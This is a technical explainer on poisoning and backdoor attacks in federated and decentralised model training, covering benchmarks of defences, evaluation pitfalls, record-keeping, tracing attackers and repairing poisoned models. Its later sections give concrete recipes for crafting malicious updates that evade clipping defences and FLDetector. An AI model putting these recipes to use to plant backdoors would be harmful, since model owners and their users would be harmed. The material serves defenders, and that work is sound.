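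A valid fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. An attacker could write a bad answer by hand, run it through the right model and submit a genuine fingerprint. The operator therefore also needs to check how likely the model was to choose those words. However, the false equation passed a check of that kind.

### Proving afterwards whose data a model used

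Huang and colleagues' CamoMark, the watermarking method described earlier, addresses a different threat, in which the coordinator is the adversary. When 3.3% of the data was marked, their test for the watermark gave a p-value of 0.018, so a signal at least that strong would appear about 2% of the time in a model that had never seen the marked text. When 13.3% was marked, the p-value was about 5 in 100 billion. The watermark does not show that the participant who added it did honest work.

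### Keeping the sensitive jobs

Pluralis-8B's training relied mainly on limiting what strangers could do. They could hold only the middle stages of the model. Pluralis ran the first stage, which receives the text, and the last, which calculates the error. Its own machines also did all the averaging. Avraham and colleagues give reliability as the reason, but this also prevents a stranger from returning a false average to everyone else.

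New machines had to pass a central admission service, which could test their memory and connection speed, check that they ran unmodified software, and choose their stage. Letting the service choose makes it harder for an attacker to gather all its machines on one stage. Admitted machines received a signed credential that expired unless renewed, so the operator could exclude a known cheater by refusing to renew it. Newcomers usually had out-of-date parameters, and those that did then spent 500 steps catching up before their own parameters counted in the average.

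These measures control who takes part, but they reveal little about what a machine does after it joins. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator cannot directly confirm that a contributor's machine is doing its assigned work. Some safeguards run on that machine, including one that shuts it down when its gradients contain invalid values, so a dishonest owner could try to remove them. After the 2025 run, Pluralis called its software check a "weak form of verification" and wrote that it should eventually add robust aggregation and checks on each stage.

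A good first step would be to change the averaging rule. Avraham and colleagues describe a rule that weights each machine by how many training examples it has processed. The machine keeps that count itself, so an attacker who got past the software check could overstate it. The trainers already have a count of the examples they send to each machine, so the operator could use that instead.

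## Testing a defence before relying on it

A defence can pass every test its designers chose and still fail against a slightly different attack. Anyone who depends on one should test it under conditions close to their own system's, against several attacks, including one designed to defeat it. Published comparisons help in choosing what to test, but their scores don't carry over directly to another system.

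### How a change of attack reverses the ranking

Dao and colleagues built BackFed to compare backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, divided unevenly among 100 participants. The coordinator drew ten at random for each round. A tenth of the participants were malicious and poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in every training batch. Once the model had finished learning, it trained for another 300 rounds with the defence switched on, so that it had time to adjust. Each attack then lasted 300 rounds, and training continued for 300 more after it ended.

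The table gives the results for eight rules. RLR, or robust learning rate, reverses the change to any parameter on which too few participants agree. Success is the attack success rate averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the highest rate is the peak in any single round. A backdoor counts as lasting for as long as its attack success rate stays above 50% after the attack stops. In the scaled attack, the malicious participants took part in only one round and multiplied their updates.

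| Rule | Fixed trigger, repeated: success | Highest rate | Rounds it lasted | Optimised trigger (IBA), repeated: success | Fixed trigger, scaled: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Size limit | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 | 100% | 0.8% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 95.9% | 70 | 100% | 23.3% |
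| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 | 100% | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 100% | 97 | 60.8% | 0.0% |

Krum was the best rule against the repeated attack with a fixed trigger and one of the worst against the scaled attack, while the reverse was true of the trimmed mean. An engineer who ran only one of these tests would have chosen a rule that performed poorly against the other attack.

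The trimmed mean removes extreme values, which scaled updates have and repeated ones don't. It probably did worse than plain averaging against the repeated attack because it also removed honest values that would have diluted the backdoor.

Krum's failure is harder to explain. Dao and colleagues suggest that it picked a scaled update because the scaled updates were close to each other. But in the earlier ten-value example, two attackers both sent −10 and Krum still rejected them, because it also counted their distances from honest updates. The failure also isn't universal, since the scaled attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time under Krum on handwritten characters.

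A single score can also miss changes over time. RLR's 11.3% looks good, but the backdoor's success rate reached 100% at some point and stayed above 50% for 97 rounds after the attackers had stopped. With rare natural inputs as the trigger, RLR scored 2.8% at the end of the attack, and the backdoor then lasted 133 rounds. The success rate must have risen sharply around the end of the attack or after it, and a tester who stopped measuring at round 300 would have missed this. With the trimmed mean, by contrast, the backdoor was strong during the attack but gone 20 rounds later.

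The ranking changes again with a different dataset. Dao and colleagues used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, to simulate 3,550 participants and drew 30 per round. Against Krum, the fixed trigger worked only 0.2% of the time, but rare natural inputs worked 96.5% of the time. RLR stopped both attacks, but IBA still succeeded against it 73.9% of the time.

BackFed's attackers didn't know which rule the coordinator used or what honest participants sent. Any rule that failed in these tests did so against an attacker who wasn't trying to get round it, and one that did well might still fail if an attacker targeted it. The benchmark also covers only backdoor attacks on models with fewer than 20 million parameters, and its main tables give one figure per combination, with no range over repeated runs.

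### How well screening methods find the attackers

Dao and colleagues also measured how accurately six screening methods picked out malicious participants. The figures below are for the repeated attack with a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 and count only rounds that included an attacker. DeepSight and RFLBAT also filter out unusual updates.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
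| No screening | | | 58.2% |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% |
| RFLBAT | 26.3% | 36.2% | 39.0% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% |

When ten of 100 participants are malicious and the coordinator draws ten for each round, rounds that include any attackers have an average of 1.49. Flagging participants at random in those rounds would therefore give a baseline precision of about 15%, and three of the six methods did worse than that.

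FLAME's figures imply that it removed about four of the ten participants per round, nearly all of them honest. An attacker who passed the filter then had about a sixth of the weight instead of a tenth, which may be why the backdoor worked better with FLAME than with no defence. BackdoorIndicator's figures imply that it flagged about nine of the ten participants in a typical round. Its recall was 66.6%, whereas flagging that many participants at random would catch about 90% of attackers.

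FLDetector had exactly the same precision and recall against all five attacks in the benchmark. These scores would be consistent with it flagging five participants each time, two of them malicious. If so, it missed eight attackers and removed only three of the 90 honest participants. Dao and colleagues criticise it for removing too many honest participants, but the missed attackers would then be the larger problem.

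Multi-Krum's lead depends on information that a real coordinator wouldn't have. Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, and it removed exactly that many, which is also why its precision and recall are equal. Without this number, a coordinator that always removed two updates would have a precision of at most 47% over all rounds, even if it ranked every attacker as most suspicious, because many rounds contain one attacker or none.

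Against IBA, Multi-Krum found 81.8% of the malicious updates, but the backdoor still worked every time. IBA's trigger fools even an unpoisoned model much of the time, so removing malicious updates can't fully stop the attack.

A defence's precision will also be far lower in a system with a smaller share of malicious participants than in a test where 10% are malicious. RFLBAT's figures imply that it flagged about 18% of honest participants. If one participant in 1,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 26% to about 0.2%.

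### Where published tests flatter the defence

In *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 50 papers that propose or study defences and found six common weaknesses.

| Weakness | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | About 30% |
| Gave all participants similar data | About 50% |
| Trained with a slow method | About 40% |
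| Did not test a large fleet of devices | 76% |
| Relied on simple attacks, such as random numbers or reversed labels | About 40% |
| Reported no results for individual participants | 96% |

Not all of these are faults in every case. A defence meant for ten hospitals doesn't need to be tested with a million phones. But each can change the result greatly, as Khan and colleagues found when they repeated some of the experiments.

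In one test, a fifth of the participants used an untargeted attack designed for the trimmed-mean aggregation rule. With federated averaging, the accuracy of a model trained on MNIST's handwritten digits fell only from 98% to 96%. The same attack lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. MNIST is so easy that a model can learn it despite the attack, so a test on it can't show whether high accuracy comes from the defence or from the easy task.

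How the data is divided among participants also matters. One common method produces groups of participants with almost identical data. Another, based on the Dirichlet distribution, gives every participant different data, which Khan and colleagues show is closer to real federated data. They compared the two methods on pictures of clothing, using the most uneven setting of each. The attack cut the trimmed mean's accuracy from 84% to 75% with similar groups, and from 86% to 59% with the Dirichlet method, because honest updates were more spread out and malicious ones were harder to distinguish from them.

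Of the weaknesses listed, only slow training makes a defence look worse. When participants sent a gradient after every step, the digit model took 2,000 rounds to train, and the attack cut its accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging, in which participants train for longer between uploads, the model needed 50 rounds, so the attacker had far less time.

Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark covers 15 attacks and 17 defences under three training methods, find a similar mismatch in the attacks. Seven of the eight model-poisoning attacks they catalogue were designed for participants that send single gradients, while most of the backdoor attacks assume longer local training. A tester who copies a published attack without checking which kind of training it was designed for may mistake a poor fit between the attack and the system for a strong defence.

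Zhang and colleagues also criticise testing defences against model poisoning separately from defences against data poisoning, since a real coordinator has to face both. They add that even updates with random values or reversed signs do noticeable damage when the only protection is basic outlier detection. These attacks are easy to run, so a test should include them at a minimum.

### Where published tests flatter the attack

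The success rates reported for attacks can be inflated too. Dao and colleagues reviewed the official code for several backdoor attacks and found bugs that had this effect. Most of the attacks added the trigger after the software had rescaled the picture, although a real attacker can only change the picture before that step. The code for A3FL, an attack with an optimised trigger, let pixel values range from −2 to 2 when the valid range was 0 to 1, and correcting this significantly weakened the attack. Neurotoxin's code used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it. The code for the 3DFed attack contained an error in its version of the DeepSight defence that made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates.

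Other attacks work as reported but depend on unlikely conditions. In the original test of DBA, the split-trigger attack, the coordinator selected all the attackers together at regular intervals. When Dao and colleagues selected participants at random, DBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for an undivided trigger of the same size. On the handwritten characters, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%.

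Many attacks also take too long to meet a strict deadline. IBA makes each malicious participant keep improving its trigger until the backdoor works well enough locally, so the coordinator might not receive the update in time. A deadline is easy to impose, but it works best against attackers who can only use the victim's phone. Someone running fake participants on a fast server could probably meet it.

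*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* shows that honest participants' learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data also strongly affect whether a backdoor succeeds. Researchers often choose these values ad hoc, which tends to make attacks look stronger and defences weaker than they would with well-tuned values.

With errors in both directions, a published score can't simply be adjusted up or down. A defender has to run the test again.

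### Making the test resemble the real system

The test should use the system's real model, training settings and number of participants per round, select participants the way the real coordinator does, and include as many attackers as the threat model allows. For a fleet of phones, how often a round includes an attacker and how much weight that attacker has matter most. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, a round of 6,500 contains 0.65 malicious phones on average, each with a weight of 1/6,500. A simulation that puts one attacker in every round of 50 phones gives that attacker 130 times as much weight.

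Testing with realistic numbers of users and attackers can change the conclusion. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by more than 300,000 users of a programming forum, drawing 50 per round. Their untargeted attack did serious damage when 20% of users were malicious, but had no effect below 2%, even on plain averaging. That result applies only to an attack that kept its updates fairly subtle, so the test should also include a single enormous update.

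When ten hospitals train a model together, the tester can have each one play the attacker in turn, because a hospital with unusual patients or a lot of data may be able to do more harm than the others. The hospitals can rehearse the attack themselves, since the coordinator can't copy their records into a simulator. They train a separate copy of the model while one of them sends poisoned updates with a harmless trigger, then delete the copy.

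The data should be real, or at least divided among participants in a realistic way. If the tester has to use a public dataset, it should be about as difficult as the real task. For example, a tester can learn little about a model that reads medical scans by measuring accuracy on MNIST.

Before running any attack, the tester should train the model from scratch twice using only honest participants, once with the defence and once with plain averaging. Comparing the two models' accuracy shows how much the defence reduces it when there is no attack. Dao and colleagues found that some defences severely reduce accuracy, or take so long to combine updates that they would be hard to use, so the tester should also record the time per round.

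The server learning rate should also match the real system's. A backdoor fades more slowly at a low rate, so a test at a low rate has to continue long after the attack ends.

### Attacking the defence on purpose

A reasonable set of attacks for most systems would be:

- random numbers and reversed signs, as a minimum check;
- a steady shift within the normal spread of honest updates;
- a backdoor planted in one round with scaled updates;
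- a backdoor planted gradually with updates of normal size, once with a fixed trigger and once with rare natural inputs;
- an optimised trigger, which the tester also tries on a model that nobody has poisoned.

If an optimised trigger works 60% of the time on the clean model and 65% on the attacked one, poisoning accounts for only 5 percentage points. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 defeat defences tuned to older ones, so the set of attacks used for testing needs regular updating. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025), for example, compromised participants all start from the same backdoored model and together steer the shared model towards it.

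The most important attack is one that the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. A general recipe starts from the average honest update $\bar\Delta$ and adds a harmful direction $v$:

$$\Delta_a=\bar\Delta+\gamma v$$

The tester then searches for the largest $\gamma$ that the defence still accepts. Suppose a coordinator discards every update longer than 1.2 and averages the rest. In the earlier ten-value example, the eight honest updates average 1.0. If the two attackers send −10, the coordinator discards both updates and gets exactly 1.0, so the defence looks perfect. But with $v=-1$, the largest accepted $\gamma$ is 2.2, which gives an update of −1.2. If both attackers send this update, the coordinator accepts both copies and gets 0.56, little more than half the honest average.

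Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean this way on the pictures of clothing. An attack that recalculated both its direction and its size every round lowered accuracy to 51%, while one that always used the same kind of direction lowered it to 59%.

They also designed an attack for FLDetector, which flags participants whose updates are far from what the coordinator predicted. Each malicious participant calculates the coordinator's prediction for its own update, $\hat\Delta_{a,t}$, and sends

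$$\Delta_{a,t}=\hat\Delta_{a,t}+\bar r\,v$$

Here $v$ has length 1, and $\bar r$ is the average distance between predicted and actual updates across participants. The malicious update is therefore about as far from its prediction as a typical honest one. When a fifth of participants were malicious and training used federated averaging, FLDetector missed every attacker on three of four datasets and two thirds of attackers on CIFAR-10. When participants sent single gradients instead, it caught more attackers on some datasets but also flagged 62% of honest participants on the clothing image dataset.

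This attacker knows a lot, including what honest participants sent. A tester should run the attack with that knowledge, to find the worst case, and again with only what a real attacker could learn from the participants it controls. If the defence fails only in the worst case, the owner may decide to accept the risk, but a defence that fails both tests isn't worth deploying against that attacker.

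### Repeating the runs and reporting the results

Training involves many random choices, including the model's starting parameters, the order of the examples, which participants are malicious and when the coordinator selects them. Software generates these choices from a number called a seed, so changing the seed gives a different run. Using the same seeds with and without the defence makes the comparison fairer, because both runs then have the same attackers in the same rounds.

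A few successful runs are weak evidence that a defence works. A defence that fails in 20% of runs still has a 33% chance of passing five in a row ($0.8^5$), but only about a 4% chance of passing 14. The tester should report the worst run as well as the average, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

When attackers are rare, some runs may include none. Those runs belong in an estimate of overall risk, but they aren't evidence that the defence works, so the report should give the number of rounds that included an attacker.

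Testers should report accuracy, attack success and false alarms together, because a defence can easily improve one while worsening another. For example, a coordinator that rejects every update keeps out backdoors but also prevents the model from learning. Testers should plot attack success over the rounds before, during and after the attack, and mark its peak. For false alarms, they should count how many honest participants the defence flags, including in rounds without attackers, and check whether it keeps flagging the same ones.

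Overall accuracy can hide serious damage. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the pictures from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and left the tenth class complete. They then attacked the trimmed mean on the full dataset and on the unbalanced version.

| | Full dataset | Unbalanced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, no attack | 71% | 68% |
| Overall accuracy, attacked | 43% | 48% |
| Average over the ten classes, no attack | 71% | 52% |
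| Average over the ten classes, attacked | 43% | 27% |

Overall accuracy can hide the harm an attack does to particular classes or participants. By that measure, the unbalanced system withstood the attack better, but the large class kept 64% accuracy while the other nine averaged about 23%. If those nine classes were rare diseases, the model would be nearly useless for the patients who have them. In a separate test on handwritten characters, an attack lowered the shared model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most participants ended up below 66%.

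The tester should set the pass marks before the first run, to avoid choosing whichever measure makes the defence look good. For example, ten hospitals might require that no hospital loses more than 1 point of accuracy when there is no attack, that no trigger's success rate in any run is more than 5 points higher than it is on a clean model, and that the defence doesn't flag the same honest hospital twice in a month.

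## Finding the damage and recovering the model

Screening will miss some attacks, so a coordinator may discover poisoning only after the harmful updates are in the model. Removing the attacker prevents further damage but doesn't repair the model. The owner has to stop releasing new versions, preserve the evidence, work out when the model changed and who changed it, then restore an earlier model or repair the current one. Most of these steps depend on records the coordinator was keeping before the attack.

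### Records to keep during training

The most useful record is the shared model, saved at regular intervals. The coordinator should also record which participants it selected in each round, whose updates it used, and how much weight it gave each update. If participants sign their updates, investigators can tie each update to a credential, although the person using that credential may have stolen it.

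Keeping every update takes far more space. If 1,000 participants each send 100 million numbers at two bytes per number, one round takes up

$$1{,}000\times100{,}000{,}000\times2\text{ bytes}=200\text{ gigabytes}$$

| Record | Size after 500 rounds |
|---|---|
| Shared model from every round | 100 GB |
| Every update | 100 TB |
| Every update from one round in ten | 10 TB |
| A 32-byte digest of every update | 16 MB |

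At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the full set of updates would cost $2,000 a month. Ten hospitals training the same model would produce only 1 terabyte of updates in 500 rounds, so they could easily keep everything. A coordinator that saves only some rounds should pick them at random and keep the choice secret, because an attacker who knew which rounds were saved could behave honestly in them. A digest lets an investigator check whether an update that a participant hands over later is the one originally sent, but it can't restore a lost update.

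*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) proposes keeping updates and models only for a fixed number of recent rounds. This caps storage, but the evidence will be gone if someone notices a backdoor a year after release.

Stored updates are also a privacy risk, because they can reveal the data they were computed from. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, point out that the extra risk depends on when an intruder breaks into the server. An intruder present since before training could have copied the updates anyway, but one who breaks in after training gets updates that would otherwise be gone. Privacy law or an agreement with participants may require the owner to delete the updates. The owner should decide before training how long to keep them, who can decrypt them, and whether an investigation suspends deletion.

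### Stopping releases and preserving evidence

When someone suspects poisoning, the owner should stop releasing new models and, if possible, return users to an older version that doesn't show the problem. The owner should also pause training, since every round gives the attacker another chance. Someone should then copy the records to storage that nobody involved in the training can alter, and switch off automatic deletion. In a consortium, each member should also preserve its training data, software and login records. The request to preserve these shouldn't describe the suspicious behaviour in detail, because the attacker may be among the recipients.

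### Finding when the model changed

If investigators have an input that the model gets wrong, they can run it and similar inputs through every saved model. They should test all the saved models rather than use binary search, because a backdoor can fade and return. If a backdoor works 2% of the time in the model from round 2,300 and 60% of the time in the one from round 2,400, they should look first between those rounds. For an untargeted attack, they can plot accuracy over time for each class and each group of users.

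An attack can build up a small, steady bias over many rounds before any of the model's answers change, so the last model that looks normal isn't necessarily clean.

### Tracing the contributors

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* presents FLForensics, which starts from one input $x$ that the model wrongly labels $y$. For each participant $k$, it calculates how far that participant's saved updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

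$$s_k=-\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t;x,y)\cdot\Delta_{k,t}$$

The sum covers the saved rounds the participant took part in, and $\alpha_t$ is the server learning rate. A high score isn't proof of an attack. If the wrong label is "pneumonia", a hospital with many pneumonia patients will also push the model towards that answer. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score with a random input in place of $x$. The hospital should score high on both inputs, while an attacker should score high mainly on $x$.

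In tests on five datasets and three attacks, with a fifth of participants malicious, FLForensics classified at least 95% of participants correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest ones. At a 3.8% error rate, a group of 1,000 participants with only one attacker would still see about 38 false accusations. The method missed 35% of attackers when each one attacked in only a fifth of rounds, although their backdoor worked only 20% of the time. It was ineffective against untargeted attacks, which have no particular input to trace.

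FLForensics needs individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. According to Chen and colleagues, more than half of the industrial platforms they list don't use secure aggregation, so coordinators on those platforms could save the individual updates they receive.

With secure aggregation, investigators can still use the saved models and selection records. They can score each participant by how much the backdoor strengthened, on average, in the rounds it joined. The packet-dropping attacker described earlier scored participants in the same way, but with a different measure. Suppose the coordinator draws 10 of 100 participants per round, and a single attacker strengthens the backdoor by 1 point whenever it takes part. The attacker averages 1 point and an honest participant about 0.09. With ten such attackers, each attacker averages 1.82 and each honest participant 0.91, which would be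 much harder to separate in real, noisy data.

This method can't work for ten hospitals that all take part in every round, since they would all have the same score. Instead, the hospitals would need to have published commitments to their updates and kept the originals, as suggested earlier. Investigators can then ask to see a particular update, but a missing copy doesn't prove guilt, because the hospital may have lost it through carelessness.

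### Going back and training again

The most reliable repair is to return to a model from well before the attack, exclude the attackers and train again. At the speed of the Japanese Gboard run, going back 700 rounds would mean repeating about nine days of training. If nobody can tell when the attack started, the owner has to repeat the whole run.

FedRecover tries to avoid most of that work. It starts again from the original, untrained model, but the coordinator estimates most of the honest participants' updates instead of asking for new ones. It can't simply replay the old updates, because participants computed them for the poisoned model. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the resulting model did little better than guessing. FedRecover therefore corrects each stored update for the difference between the recovered model $\hat w_t$ and the old one $w_t$:

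$$\hat\Delta_{k,t}=\Delta_{k,t}+H_{k,t}(\hat w_t-w_t)$$

Here $H_{k,t}$ estimates how participant $k$'s update changes when the model changes. To keep errors from building up, participants compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five rounds. They also compute real updates whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover cut the backdoor's success rate to 1% and matched the 7% error of full retraining on ordinary digits, with 88% less work for participants than retraining. The coordinator needed up to 200 gigabytes of extra storage in these experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million participants who each take part in 100 rounds would require about 100 terabytes, even with a small image model.

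Later results are less favourable. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on handwritten digits after an attack by 6 of 20 participants.

| Method | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.8% | 97.8% | |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |
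| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |

In the newer test, FedRecover removed the backdoor but took longer than retraining and lost over 7 points of accuracy. The two papers measure efficiency differently, which matters because FedRecover reduces participants' work by giving the coordinator more. Training also differed, because participants in the newer test made five passes through their data per round, so their updates were further from the single gradients that FedRecover's correction assumes. FedRecover may still be worthwhile for phones with little battery power, but retraining may be better if the model's owner mainly wants a clean model quickly.

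FedEraser also uses stored updates, but honest participants do some new training in each round to correct the direction of those updates. Crab, from *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), saves only the most important history and restarts from a model that the attackers had not yet affected much.

All of these methods depend on identifying the attackers correctly. Khan and colleagues found that attackers who evade detection can take part in FedRecover's recovery and make the result worse. Full retraining has the same weakness. In one test, FLForensics missed two of 20 attackers, and the backdoor still had a 5.6% success rate after retraining, down from 17.4%.

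### Removing the attacker's influence directly

Subtracting an attacker's past updates from the current model doesn't fully undo them, because they also changed every honest update that came later. Newer methods remove what they can and rely on further training by honest participants to repair the rest.

FAUN, Zhao and colleagues' method, averages each attacker's last ten updates, adjusts the average to be as harmful as possible on a small set of clean data, then removes it from the model. It does this for ten rounds while honest participants train, followed by 40 rounds of ordinary training. The signs in the paper's equations are worth checking before implementing the method. Training subtracts gradients from the model, and the repair step as printed subtracts the attackers' gradients again, which would reinforce the attack instead of undoing it.

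Pruning sets selected parameters to zero. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) prunes large parameters on which malicious and honest participants disagree most, using only the models from the latest round to choose them. In backdoor tests on small photographs, it pruned 3% to 12% of the parameters in selected layers. After one to three rounds of honest training, the backdoor's success rate had fallen from 73–93% to 2–5%, and ordinary accuracy had fallen by at most 2 points. Full retraining took 23 to 56 rounds.

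These tests had at most 20 participants, and the attackers were still sending poisoned updates when the coordinator caught them. If an attacker had stopped months earlier, the latest round would contain no poisoned updates to compare. The researchers also deliberately pruned an honest participant to simulate a mistake. Accuracy on that participant's own data fell by 5 to 15 points, and a hospital with unusual patients might lose more.

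Published results for the same method can disagree, as they do for NoT, which reverses the signs of parameters in one layer and then retrains. Romandini and colleagues found that NoT removed backdoors, though slowly, while *FedCARE* (2026) reports that a backdoor still worked more than 25% of the time after NoT. FedCARE's own method reduced that rate to zero.

### When further clean training is enough

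The simplest repair is to exclude the attackers and keep training. Romandini and colleagues found that ten rounds of this weakened backdoors but did not remove them. Some of the backdoors that Dao and colleagues tested lasted for hundreds of rounds.

Clean training removes a backdoor when honest participants' examples contradict it. A model that has memorised a link between a white square and the label "bird" gradually loses it as correctly labelled pictures strengthen the link between real features and labels. Backdoors with rare triggers can survive because honest participants have few examples that contradict them.

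A simple model shows how the server learning rate $\alpha$ affects this. If honest updates oppose the backdoor with strength $c$, its strength after $t$ clean rounds is

$$b_t=b_0\,(1-\alpha c)^t$$

With $c=0.02$, the backdoor loses half its strength in 34 rounds at a learning rate of 1, but takes about 346 rounds at a rate of 0.1. If $c$ is zero, the backdoor never fades, whatever the learning rate. Because a high rate makes a backdoor easier to plant, Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. A coordinator could also raise the rate temporarily during recovery if only trusted participants are training.

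The coordinator could instead train the model on its own clean data. In the digit tests by Cao and colleagues, this approach needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover, and it worked much worse when the coordinator's data had a different mix of digits from the participants' data.

### Testing the repaired model

The repaired model should pass the same tests as a new one, including tests of accuracy for each group it serves. Investigators should try the known backdoor trigger and variations of it, and compare the results with those from a clean model. They should repeat the tests after further training in case the backdoor returns.

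Attackers can also target the repair itself. *BadFU* (2025) describes a backdoor that stays mostly inactive until the coordinator removes a particular contribution. In one test, the removal raised the backdoor's success rate from 15% to 86%. A coordinator should therefore be suspicious of requests to delete a participant's influence, and should test for new backdoors as well as the one it meant to remove.

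Removing a backdoor doesn't prove that all of the attacker's influence is gone. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) explains that backdoor examples usually conflict with everyone else's data, which makes them easier to forget than ordinary examples. A subtler bias introduced by the attacker could survive a repair that removes the backdoor completely.

### The record of real attacks

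Most of what researchers know about poisoned training comes from simulations. Cruz described a real attack on an open training run, but the account is too brief to show how often poisoning succeeds in practice or how well any of these repairs would work.

A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that attacks are rare. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, and an untargeted attack can look like bad data or a software fault. Most of the platforms that Chen and colleagues list have no stated protection against poisoning, so their users may have no tool to alert them to an attack. With secure aggregation, an owner who notices damage may be unable to show that anyone caused it. Companies and hospitals may also prefer not to publicise an attack. If owners noticed, confirmed and published only one attack in 50, the chance of seeing no reports after 20 attacks would be 67%.
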